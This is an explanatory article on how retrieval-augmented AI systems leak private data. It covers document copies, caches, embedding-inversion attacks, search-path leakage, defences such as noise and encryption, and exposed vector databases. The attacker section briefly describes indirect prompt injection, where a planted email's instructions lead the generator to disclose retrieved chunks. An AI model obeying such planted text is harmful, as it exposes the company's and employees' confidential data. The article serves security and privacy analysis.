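# Privacy leakage through the document stores of retrieval-augmented AI systems

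## How retrieval moves knowledge out of the model and into a document store

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches an external document store and gives a language model the passages it finds along with the user's question. On its own, a language model can draw only on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, which contain nothing newer than the training data and nothing from a company's private files. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, and it has become the usual way to apply a language model to an organisation's own documents. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call it the architecture of nearly every enterprise deployment.

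Retrieval also changes where private information is stored. To make its files searchable, a company has to copy them, in pieces and in several formats, and different people can access each copy. Information can leak through the assistant's answers, the search step, the stored index or the firm that hosts the index.

### From a folder of files to an answer

A mid-sized company might give its staff an assistant that can search personnel files, supplier contracts, and email. Someone in purchasing might use it to find out how much notice the company must give to end its contract with a haulage firm.

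Long before that question arrives, a connector program has copied text out of the HR system, the contract archive and the mail server. These copies form the corpus, the collection of documents that the assistant can retrieve from. The program also copies metadata such as title, author, date, folder and, if the developers included it, a list of who may read the original. The text is then cleaned. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, advises stripping out headers, footers and page numbers because they disturb the search. This is sound advice for search quality, but it also removes any "strictly confidential" notice in a footer.

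A program then cuts each document into chunks, short passages that the system indexes and retrieves separately. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can split connected text, as the DSK guidance notes. Another method uses a small language model to divide the text by meaning. Either way, one personnel file becomes perhaps twenty chunks, and each has to carry the original file's restrictions.

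Next, an embedding model turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get nearby vectors. The database stores these vectors with the chunks themselves or with a link to them. When the purchasing question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the search looks for the stored vectors closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector $q$ and a chunk vector $d$:

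$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Suppose each vector has three numbers instead of a thousand. A query at (1, 2, 2) and a contract clause at (2, 1, 2) have a dot product of 8 and lengths of 3 each, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A canteen email at (2, −2, 1) has a similarity of 0 to the query. Some systems use straight-line distance instead. If every vector has length 1, both measures give the same ranking, because $\lVert q-d\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(q,d)$, so distance falls as cosine rises.

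Comparing the query with every stored vector takes time in proportion to the size of the corpus, so large systems use an approximate index. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) describes a widely used one, HNSW, which is built from layers of graphs. Every vector goes into the bottom layer, with links to a limited number $M$ of its neighbours, and a random draw decides whether it also joins higher layers. At the usual setting, about one vector in $M$ reaches the second layer and one in $M^2$ the third, so the top layer holds a few vectors joined by long links. A search starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current vector, the search continues from that vector in the layer below, where the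 links are shorter. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far and examines the neighbours of the closest candidate it has not yet examined. It stops when the nearest remaining candidate is farther from the query than every vector on the list. On low-dimensional data, the number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the corpus size. However, the search sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour, and the links take up 60 to 450 bytes per item in addition to the vectors themselves.

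The search selects chunks only by their distance from the question. If the system returns the three closest chunks (top-k retrieval with k = 3), the purchasing question might retrieve the termination clause of the haulage contract, an email from the legal department about the same contract, and a passage on notice periods from the file of a driver whom the company is about to dismiss. These chunks are close to the question because all three are about giving notice. Unless someone has added a permission check, the system passes the driver's passage to the model with the other two.

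Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, write the last steps compactly. For a question $q$ and a corpus $D$, the retriever returns a set of chunks $R(q,D)$, the system joins these to the question, and the language model $M$ produces the answer:

$$a = M\big(R(q,D)\,\Vert\,q\big)$$

The language model acts as the generator. It receives the chunks as plain text in its prompt, and the formula does not distinguish chunks the model may quote from chunks it should keep secret. The system builds a new prompt for each question and does not change the model's parameters.

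### Seven copies of the same contract

By the time the employee has an answer, the haulage contract exists in up to seven forms.

| Copy | What it holds in the example | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | The contract, personnel file or email in its original system | Staff with rights in that system, and its administrators |
| Chunk text | The same wording, cut into passages | Administrators and host of the vector database; users, by way of the answers |
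| Vector | Numbers from which an attacker can often rebuild much of the passage | Administrators and host of the database; the supplier of a remote embedding model |
| Metadata | Titles, authors, dates, folders, access labels | Administrators and host; users, where the assistant cites its sources |
| Prompt | The question, the retrieved chunks, earlier turns of the conversation | Whoever runs the generator |
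| Cache | Earlier questions with their answers; the model provider's own short-term copy of prompts | Any user who asks something similar; the provider |
| Log | Questions, answers and often the retrieved chunks | Engineers, auditors, firms that supply monitoring tools |

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found a small literature on protecting vectors, but no mention of protecting the original text chunks the vectors point to. This omission is odd, since a thief can read stolen chunks without decoding anything.

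To save money, many systems keep an easily overlooked cache of question-and-answer pairs and reuse an answer when a new question has nearly the same meaning. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that such a semantic cache gives one user an answer composed for another. If an HR manager has asked about the driver's notice period, a similar question from someone in purchasing could bring up the stored answer without retrieval or the permission check that goes with it. The generator's provider may also keep a cache of prompts, which the company cannot inspect and can control only by contract. Darapaneni and colleagues' inventory also includes the conversation history and, where a company trains a model on its own chats, the model's parameters.

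### Knowledge in parameters and knowledge in a store

The company could instead have fine-tuned a model, that is, continued its training on the contracts, files and emails. Training would have spread the influence of the driver's notice period over a great many parameters, leaving no record to open, correct or remove. Every user of the model would get the same parameters, so an administrator could not set a permission on the notice period either.

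A fine-tuned model memorises some of its training text, and an attacker who supplies the opening of a memorised email can sometimes get the model to complete it. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) summarises earlier measurements by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, in which the amount of extractable text grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, of the number of duplicates in the training data, and of the length of the opening the attacker supplied. Deleting the text afterwards means retraining the model. Methods for making a model unlearn a document exist, but Darapaneni and colleagues class them as research results rather than deployed controls.

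A document store is far easier to manage than a model's parameters. Administrators can correct a document, remove it, or restrict access to a group such as the HR department. The DSK guidance lists as an advantage of RAG that a company can easily update, delete and disclose what the vector database holds about a person. European law may require the company to do this, and it can hardly do so for a model's parameters. The same guidance warns that adding a store does not remedy unlawful training of the model. Facts from that training can also still appear in answers that were supposed to rest on the documents alone.

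Moving knowledge into a document store creates two problems. First, deletion works only if it covers every copy. Darapaneni and colleagues list the document, its chunks, its embeddings, any cached answer that cites it and any summary made from it, and add that most deployments keep no map from a person to the chunks about that person. The index also needs extra work, since the procedures Malkov and Yashunin describe insert vectors, search for them and choose their links, but do not remove any. Second, the store holds the text word for word and makes it searchable by meaning. An attacker on a fine-tuned model gets fragments and has to guess which are real, while someone who gets into the store can search it for "dismissal" and read the driver's file.

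### Training-data leakage with and without retrieval

Researchers first compared the two arrangements on a forerunner of today's systems, the kNN language model. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, gave such a model a private datastore with one entry for every word position in the private text: a vector for the preceding words, together with the word that came next. To predict a word, the system finds the $k$ stored contexts nearest to the current one and takes a vote among their next words, with closer contexts counting for more. It then mixes the outcome with the language model's own prediction:

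$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{k\text{NN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

The private text was the Enron collection, about 500,000 emails by employees of the failed energy company, and the language model was GPT-2. The attackers could request completions and see the probability the model assigned to any text. They extracted 28 phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails, and 35 from the unmodified GPT-2 with the emails in its datastore. The paper concludes that the datastore leaks more than fine-tuning does, but the counts are close. Five of the seven extra items were web addresses, and the fine-tuned model leaked more whole passages, with 620 good reconstructions compared with 591 from the datastore. Fine-tuning on the emails and also keeping them in the datastore leaked the most identifiers, 54, but also gave the most accurate model.

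A kNN model never puts a passage into a prompt, so these numbers do not apply directly to RAG. A year later, Zeng and colleagues tested whether RAG changes how much a model reveals of its *training* data. In separate experiments in the same paper, they got chat models to repeat passages from the retrieval corpus. For the training-data tests, they used GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model whose training data include the Enron emails. In one attack, they sent 5,000 prompts designed to draw out contact details. In another, they gave the model the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 1,000 training texts and counted how often its continuation closely matched the original.

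| Added to the attacker's prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Texts reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
| 50 tokens of random noise | 62 | 17 | 24 | 211 |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 252 | 7 | 24 | 203 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

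The drop from 245 email addresses to 2 is often cited in favour of RAG. (The paper's prose puts reconstructions with retrieval below 40, but the paper also reports 70 for Wikipedia.) The bottom row is closest to the company assistant, because the corpus in that test contained contact details. There the model also gave out 20 email addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses from the retrieved emails. From both sources together, the attacker obtained 82 phone numbers, compared with 27 from the model alone. Far fewer email addresses leaked in total, but part of the leak had only moved from the parameters to the store.

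Each of those attacks consisted of a single question. Khaderi and colleagues instead used ten-turn conversations to attack three larger open models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, all trained on data that include the Enron emails. The corpus was Wikipedia text, and a full scan of it found none of the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers they targeted. They counted an item as leaked only if it was absent from the input the model had just received. In the main experiment, this rule excluded between 29 and 53 percent of the raw matches. The model could have copied most of the excluded matches from the attacker's own prompt.

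Retrieval still reduced leakage, but much less when the model could see earlier turns. It cut leakage by 74 to 83 percent when the history was cleared before each turn, and by 26 to 38 percent when the full history stayed in the prompt, as in an ordinary chat assistant. For Pythia-12B, the average number of leaked items per conversation fell from 1.87 to 0.33 with cleared history, and from 1.57 to 1.16 with full history. Keeping just one previous turn brought leakage back to the full-history level or slightly above it.

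The paper also tests why retrieval helps by replacing the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With cleared history, the random passages reproduced 91 to 99.5 percent of the reduction, so nearly all of the protection came from having extra text in the prompt, whether or not it was relevant. With full history, they reproduced 47 to 78 percent, and the measurements were too noisy to show what caused the rest. The noise row in the table above suggests the same effect of extra text for email addresses, but not for reconstructed texts.

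These are older base models without chat training, chosen because the training corpus had to be public, and a current commercial assistant may behave differently. Some of the matches may also be guesses, since a model given a name can construct a plausible company address from it, but the effect of the history remained after every address that could have been guessed this way was removed. Only 18 to 28 percent of the new strings that looked like email addresses were real ones. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a model on its personnel files and relies on retrieval to stop the model from revealing them would be depending on a side effect of long prompts.

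### Who might attack, and which copies they reach

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, classify attackers by whether they can inspect the system's internals or see only its answers, and by whether they already know part of the training data or the corpus. The combinations give four types, from an observer with neither advantage to an insider with both. This works well for formal definitions, but it does not separate out another customer of the same service or the firm that hosts the index, and a company that buys an assistant has to consider both. Classifying attackers by their relationship to the system makes it easier to say what each can reach.

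An outsider without an account should have no access. If the company opens the assistant to the public, outsiders can see its answers, including any chunks the generator repeats. If the vector database is exposed to the internet without a password, outsiders can read the chunk text, vectors and metadata directly. Such exposure is plausible because early releases of several vector databases had no authentication, according to Darapaneni and colleagues.

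Authorised users start from a better position because the system is supposed to answer them. They can ask as often as they like, adjust each question to the last answer, and receive cached answers to their colleagues' questions. They can also learn private information without meaning any harm, like the employee in purchasing who asked only about haulage and learned of the driver's dismissal. Staff who maintain the system can usually open the logs and the chunk store directly. Bodea and colleagues note that in many organisations both technical and non-technical employees may have access to every stored document.

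Another tenant is a different customer whose data sit on the same infrastructure. This attacker has no rights to any of the company's copies and can reach them only through a fault, such as a missing filter in a shared index or a cache that serves both customers. BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*, a leaflet from the Bavarian data protection commissioner, states that disclosure to other users of the same language model need not be feared, provided that the system runs in isolation or with strict separation of tenants and a suitable configuration.

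The host of the index has the widest view of the stored data because it holds the chunk text, vectors and metadata for the whole corpus. It also receives the vector of each new question. Encrypting the disks gives little protection against the host, since ordinary similarity search has to work on unencrypted vectors.

An attacker who plants a document starts with no read access and needs only a way to get text into the corpus. If a company indexes its email, anyone who knows an employee's address can add text by emailing them. Arzanipour and colleagues count such an attack as successful once the retriever returns the planted text for a chosen question, which requires no change to the retriever or the generator. The planted text then sits in the prompt next to genuine chunks. If it contains instructions and the generator follows them (indirect prompt injection), the attacker can obtain those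 chunks too, as long as some channel carries the output back.

How much text a model supplier sees depends on which model it supplies. A remote embedding service receives every chunk of the corpus when the company builds its index, and every question afterwards. A remote generator receives only the prompts, so it receives the driver's file only when a question retrieves it. If the company runs both models on its own machines, the suppliers receive none of this traffic. A supplier that had tampered with a model before delivery would then have to get the text out through the model's output.

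## What stored embeddings reveal about the text

A company that distrusts the host of its index can keep the text of the chunks on its own machines and send the host only vectors. The host finds the stored vectors closest to a question's vector and returns their reference numbers, and the company looks up the chunks itself. This keeps the driver's personnel file from the host only if nobody can turn a vector back into text.

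An embedding can be large enough to hold the text it represents. A common type has 768 numbers, which take 3,072 bytes at four bytes each, while a chunk of 200 English words takes about 1,200 bytes. *Memory Tokens* (2025) shows that a single vector can hold a passage exactly. Its method adjusts one vector until an unchanged language model, given that vector as input, reproduces the passage word for word. That vector is made only to reproduce the text, whereas a search encoder is trained to place texts on similar subjects close together, which does not require it to keep names, dates or word order. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this detail it keeps anyway.

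### Rebuilding a text by repeated guessing

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated embedding inversion as a search problem. Given a target vector $e$ from an encoder $\phi$, their attack, Vec2Text, looks for the text whose own vector points in the same direction:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos\big(\phi(x),e\big)$$

Vec2Text tries to recover a text from its embedding by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. An attacker cannot try every text, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{143}$ different texts of 32 tokens. The attacker first runs millions of public texts through the encoder and trains a language model to write each text from its vector. This model makes the first guess from the target vector, and the attacker embeds that guess. A second model, the corrector, receives both vectors, their difference and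 the words of the guess, and writes a new version. The attacker embeds the new version and repeats the correction for up to 50 rounds. In the strongest setting, the attack keeps several versions in each round and continues with those closest to the target vector.

In one example, the hidden sentence gives 25 August 1954 and Ebingen as the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had the right name but a birthday in 1974 and the wrong town, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession but still the wrong day and town, yet its similarity was already 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly. An attacker who stops early may therefore recover a convincing text with false details. At a similarity of exactly 1, the attacker can be practically certain of the text, because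 Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts share a vector.

The attack recovered 92 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open search encoder. It did less well on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, where the results fell steeply as passages got longer.

| Encoder and text length | Exact on first guess | Exact after 50 rounds | Exact with several versions per round | Shared tokens (score out of 100) |
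|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 84 |

The last column, for the strongest setting, shows that exact recovery understates the leak. Only 8 percent of the 81-token texts were recovered exactly, but most of their words were recovered. Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database, cut to 32 tokens each, with fake names in place of the real ones. Even though the inverter had been trained on Wikipedia, it recovered 89 percent of the full names. It reproduced only 26 percent of the notes exactly and did worst on detailed medical terms. But even partial recovery of the driver's file would leak private information if it included the name and the word "dismissal".

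### Longer texts, newer encoders and specialised subjects

Many chunks are longer than any text in these tests. A 200-word passage has around 260 tokens, and Morris and colleagues tested texts of up to 128. At 128 tokens, their reconstructions of news articles scored 14.5 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Their reconstructions of Quora questions, which were about 16 tokens long, scored 95.5.

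Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the published models. They confirmed the main result, with 94 percent exact recovery at 32 tokens, but found that an inverter works well only near the length it was trained on. The only ada-002 inverter available to them, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered 4.8 percent of the 32-token texts, compared with 60.9 percent for the original 32-token model. Their scores on some unfamiliar collections were also well below the published ones. On the biomedical texts of BioASQ, BLEU was 8.6 instead of 22.8, which they suspect is due to differences in model versions and sample sizes. Attackers can partly get around the length problem when a system cuts chunks after a fixed number of characters, because the chunks are nearly equal in length and attackers can train an inverter for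 that length.

Strings without much meaning are harder to recover, but inverters can still recover some of them. The ada-002 inverter recovered 36 percent of leaked passwords classed as easy, 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones from their vectors. The GTR-base inverter recovered none. Each vector represented only one password, so these rates do not apply to a password in the middle of a long chunk.

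Newer commercial encoders also leak text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained inverters for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed and compared them with GTR-base on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They allowed only five rounds and one version per round, so an attacker who used more of either might do better. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

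| Type of text | GTR-base (768 numbers) | mistral-embed (1,024) | text-embedding-3-small (1,536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health texts are short requests of the kind people type into a chatbot, and patient records might give very different results. Many of the requests probably open with the same stock phrases, which an inverter can guess without much help from the vector, and the study has no baseline to show how often this happens. Each column also comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Training the inverter for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which is modest for a determined attacker.

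On specialised text, an attack's success depends heavily on how well the attacker has prepared. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, cites a test in which an off-the-shelf inverter recovered almost nothing from unprotected vectors of clinical notes. It scored 0.009 on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. The inverter of Morris and colleagues had not been trained on clinical notes either, but they had cut the notes to the length of its training texts. Since a low score can come from a weak attacker, it is little evidence that a defence works unless the same attack succeeds on the unprotected index.

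Researchers have also rebuilt whole pages from indexes of page images. Some newer systems skip text extraction and embed an image of each page, storing one vector for every small patch, or about a thousand per page. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and used it to attack such an index. Text-recognition software could read 47 percent of the original words on the rebuilt pages, and 45 percent of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When the researchers used the rebuilt pages as queries, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4 percent of the time.

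This kind of index stores about 320,000 numbers per page, row by row, so these results are little evidence of what a single 768-number vector would reveal. The results also depend on the encoder. With a second encoder, the correct page still came first 70.2 percent of the time, but submitting the most similar training page would have got more of the words right than the attack did.

### What the attacker needs to have

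Vec2Text requires many texts paired with their vectors, and access to the encoder to check each guess. Anyone can buy both for a commercial encoder. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million 70-token texts at $35. A company could make the attack harder by training its own encoder and keeping it private, but researchers have since developed attacks with fewer requirements.

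*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) assumes an attacker who cannot query the encoder but has a leaked set of texts with their vectors. The attacker trains a substitute that imitates the encoder and uses it to develop a model that turns vectors back into text. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier attacks needed 100,000 to several million samples, while its own attack needs only a few. The attacker trains a text generator on public data using their own encoder, then learns a matrix that maps the company's vectors into that encoder's space.

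Other attacks need no leaked pairs but do query the encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which works on any encoder without a specially trained inverter and recovers the key content of a text more reliably than its wording. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran ZSinvert on vectors with added noise. The reconstructions had cosine similarities to the originals of 0.86 to 0.96, but a BLEU score of only about 1. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes candidate sentences. The attack embeds them with the company's encoder and uses the results to keep improving a linear map between the two vector spaces.

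Every attack that *Embedding Inference Attack* compares needs either the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and their vectors. Keeping the encoder private removes the first option, although the comparison does not rule out an attack that needs neither. Pairs may be easy to get without a leak. If the company's assistant is open to the public, an employee of the database host can type in a question and see its vector arrive at the database. Hiding which public encoder the company uses is also weak protection. In the page-image attack, Liu and colleagues identified the encoder from the stored vectors alone, by checking which of 13 public encoders produced vectors of the same format and closest to the stored ones.

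### What a host learns by watching the search

If the company encrypts its vectors, the host can no longer invert them, but it may still see which ones each search reads. In an HNSW index, a search moves along links between neighbouring vectors, so a host that records the sequence of reads can work out the links. A link means that two items are about similar things. If the host learns the subject of one item by other means, it can guess the subject of the items around it. (A host that holds unencrypted vectors has no need of this, since it can calculate every distance itself.)

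In *PRAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this leak in a system that encrypts both the documents and the questions. They simulated an attacker who watches 10,000 searches of a 100,000-item index. To hide the paths, PRAG mixes in random dummy searches through the graph and pads real searches to a fixed length. It can also periodically re-encrypt everything and rebuild the graph, which makes old observations useless. Recall in the table is the share of the right results that appear among the ten the search returns.

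| Dummy searches | Graph rebuilt | Links recovered | False links among the attacker's guesses | Recall | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 34.7% | 8.2% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| 10% | Never | 18.3% | 21.6% | 72.31% | 1.10× |
| 30% | Never | 6.8% | 48.7% | 71.92% | 1.28× |
| None | Every 1,000 searches | 5.1% | 41.7% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| 30% | Every 1,000 searches | 1.1% | 83.5% | 71.92% | 1.28× |

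The survey by Liu and colleagues reports PRAG's improvement as a drop from 18.3 to 6.8 percent, but the starting figure is for an index that already uses some dummies. Compared with an unprotected index, using 30 percent dummies cut the recovered links by four fifths, while lowering recall by half a percentage point and increasing search time by 28 percent. The search times in the table don't include rebuilding the index. Building the encrypted index took 398 seconds, and repeating that after every 1,000 searches of 1.29 seconds each would add almost a third to the server's work.

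Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the attacker's success. The limit is $Q/((1+\rho)N)$ plus a negligible term, where $Q$ is the number of searches between rebuilds, $\rho$ is the share of dummies and $N$ is the number of items. If success means the share of links recovered, their measurements exceed this limit. With a rebuild every 1,000 searches and no dummies, the formula gives 1 percent, but the simulated attacker recovered 5.1 percent. The measurements are therefore a better guide for a company choosing its settings.

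### Noise, rounding and shuffling

Search and inversion both rely on similar texts having nearby vectors. This lets a search find the right passage, and it lets an attacker tell whether a new guess at the text is better than the last. A protection has to prevent inversion without breaking search.

The simplest attempt adds random noise to every number before storage. Morris and colleagues used

$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x)=\phi(x)+\sigma\varepsilon$$

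where each entry of $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At $\sigma=0.01$, search quality over a range of test collections fell by about 2 percent on average, while the BLEU of reconstructions dropped to 13 percent of its original value. At $\sigma=0.1$, search stopped working altogether. The usable range is narrow because noise on $d$ numbers moves the vector by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With 768 numbers, that is 0.28 at the lower setting and 2.8 at the higher one. A vector of length 1 still points in roughly the same direction after a shift of 0.28, but a shift of 2.8 swamps it.

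Wang and colleagues explain why this small amount of noise does so much damage to Vec2Text. If the attacker can query only the noisy encoder, both the target vector and the vector of every guess contain noise. The difference between them, which guides the corrector, then contains noise of about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 0.39. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks until the corrector's input is mostly noise.

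Their own attack cleans both vectors before comparing them. The usual way to train a denoiser $h$ is to compare its output with the clean vector, which this attacker never sees. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a result from statistics, offers a substitute. For a noisy vector $y$, training minimises

$$\lVert h(y)-y\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

where $\mathrm{div}\,h$ measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The first term keeps the denoiser from moving the vector too far, and the second penalises it for letting the noise straight through. Averaged over the noise, the whole expression equals the squared distance between the output and the clean vector, so the denoiser can learn from noisy vectors alone.

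For GTR-base, evaluated at up to 32 tokens, BLEU was 63 without noise. With noise at $\sigma=0.01$, an inverter trained directly on noisy vectors scored 19, and the denoiser raised the score to 49. For GTE-base, an encoder built differently, the corresponding scores were 44, 12 and 32. Doubling the noise lowered the score of the attack with the denoiser on GTR-base only to 40. On news texts, which averaged 61 tokens, the noise added little protection, since the attack scored 8 with noise and 10 with clean vectors.

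*TextCrafter* (2025) proposes a more carefully calibrated noise and sets two conflicting conditions for such a defence. The protected vector must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original vector and give the same search results, but the text that a decoder $\mathcal{A}$ reconstructs from it must be clearly less similar to the original text than it would be without the noise. Whether the noise meets the privacy condition depends on the choice of $\mathcal{A}$. Wang and colleagues exploited this weakness, since noise that defeats one decoder can fail against another built with the noise in mind.

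The same doubt applies to rounding. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, this cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 with no loss of search quality. On Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Rounding also saves storage, so a company has little reason not to do it. But the inverter in this test was trained on unrounded vectors, and an attacker could easily round the training vectors too.

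The low-overhead defenses for page-image indexes are to store a page's vectors in random order or to merge similar ones. Liu and colleagues found that either measure cut the share of recovered words from 47 to about 8 percent. They then trained a model to predict each shuffled vector's position on the page. With the order restored, the rebuilt page could be matched to the correct original 93.5 percent of the time, up from 3.8 percent. They found no comparable way to undo the merging.

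### Encryption that still allows search

Ordinary encryption makes similarity search impossible because it scrambles the distances between vectors, but distance-preserving encryption keeps them. The company applies the same secret transformation to every vector before uploading it and to each question's vector, so the host can run a normal index at normal speed. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, one such system, ppRAG, lowered the BLEU of Vec2Text reconstructions from 83 to 12. Such evidence is scarce, since only 7 of the survey's 118 papers mainly measure whether someone can reconstruct the corpus by a route other than the assistant's answers.

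Encryption that preserves the distances between vectors lets the host measure them. The host can see which items are close to one another, and so learns at least as much as PRAG's dummy searches try to hide. The secret transformation may also be open to attack. If it were a plain rotation of 768-number vectors, someone with 768 suitable pairs of original and encrypted vectors could calculate it exactly, so a scheme needs something more, such as randomness. Li and colleagues excluded an older family of schemes, which preserves inner products, from their comparison because attackers can break it with the encrypted data alone.

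Homomorphic encryption reveals much less, because it lets a server add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. PRAG uses it to calculate encrypted similarity scores. The server cannot directly test which of two encrypted scores is larger, so PRAG approximates the comparison with polynomials, which introduces small errors. If the scores of two chunks differ by $\delta$, errors of $\delta/2$ can be enough to swap them. In this mode, a search of 100,000 items took 1.29 seconds, with the recall of about 72 percent shown above. In a second mode, the server sends the encrypted scores back to the company, which decrypts them and chooses each step. Recall rose to 74.45 percent, but a search took 7.91 seconds and used 78.5 megabytes of traffic, compared with 4.1 megabytes in the first mode. Other encrypted systems in the same test took 166 to 4,107 seconds.

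These times would be tolerable for many office assistants, but PRAG assumes a single trusted client who owns the documents, holds the key and asks the questions. If HR and purchasing shared that key, the encryption would not stop either department from reading the other's documents.

Trusted hardware avoids arithmetic on encrypted data by decrypting the vectors inside a protected area of the processor, called an enclave, and searching them there. The company then has to trust the chip's design instead of the host. An enclave also may not hide which parts of memory a search reads, so the host might still trace the links. Enclave systems differ in what they protect, and the one in Li and colleagues' comparison protects the question but leaves the documents in plain text.

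The generator needs readable text, whichever method protects the index. After an encrypted search, PRAG's client decrypts the passages and sends them to the language model as plaintext. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that encrypting vectors or hiding search paths does not stop the model from quoting those passages to a user. The employee in purchasing who asks about notice periods can still learn of the driver's dismissal, even if the host cannot read the index.

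## Exposed databases, breached hosts and copies that survive deletion

Many vector databases store the chunk text next to the vectors, so an intruder who gets in often doesn't need to invert the vectors to read it. The intruder also gets files from more than one department. In the company with the haulage contract, the HR system, the contract archive and the mail server each have their own accounts, so a stolen password for one opens only that one. But the connector program has copied text from all three into a single database, and the assistant's key opens all of it because the assistant must be able to search everything.

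Administrators can limit what a key gives access to. The vector database Qdrant supports read-only keys and keys restricted to particular collections (named groups of stored items), according to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*. Restricted keys keep HR's documents separate from purchasing's only if the company has put them in different collections, and an assistant that searches both still needs access to both.

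### Databases open to the internet

Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, requires no authentication unless the person who installs it turns it on. In April 2025, the security firm UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases that anyone could reach over the internet. The firm requested a list of each server's collections and then their contents. About a third (406) returned data, and the others returned an authentication error or were empty.

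Most of the 406 open databases held little unique data, and UpGuard found that people mainly used them for rudimentary experiments. The number of collections in a database roughly indicates how heavily it was used. Of the open databases, 60 percent had more than one collection, 32 percent had five or more, and one had 4,315. Several appeared to supply working chatbots with descriptions of flats and hotels in and around India, which the operators would have shown to any visitor. A server full of customer support chats was more worrying. A marketing service for online shops had apparently loaded the chats so that its chatbot could learn from earlier answers. The most notable database exposed personal information about Canva Creators, who contribute to the design platform Canva.

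The survey is therefore good evidence that people leave these databases open, but weak evidence that much private data has leaked this way. It covered only one product, and a scan from outside misses databases on internal networks, where a curious employee might find that they also lack a password. Leaving a database open also risks tampering. UpGuard showed on a demonstration database that an anonymous visitor could delete correct documents and add misleading ones.

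Even one open database can cause a serious leak. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes a Qdrant server without authentication that held over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. LeakIX, which sells scan results, looks for six kinds of vector and search database but doesn't report how many are open. Its claim that almost nobody secures AI infrastructure is based on examples.

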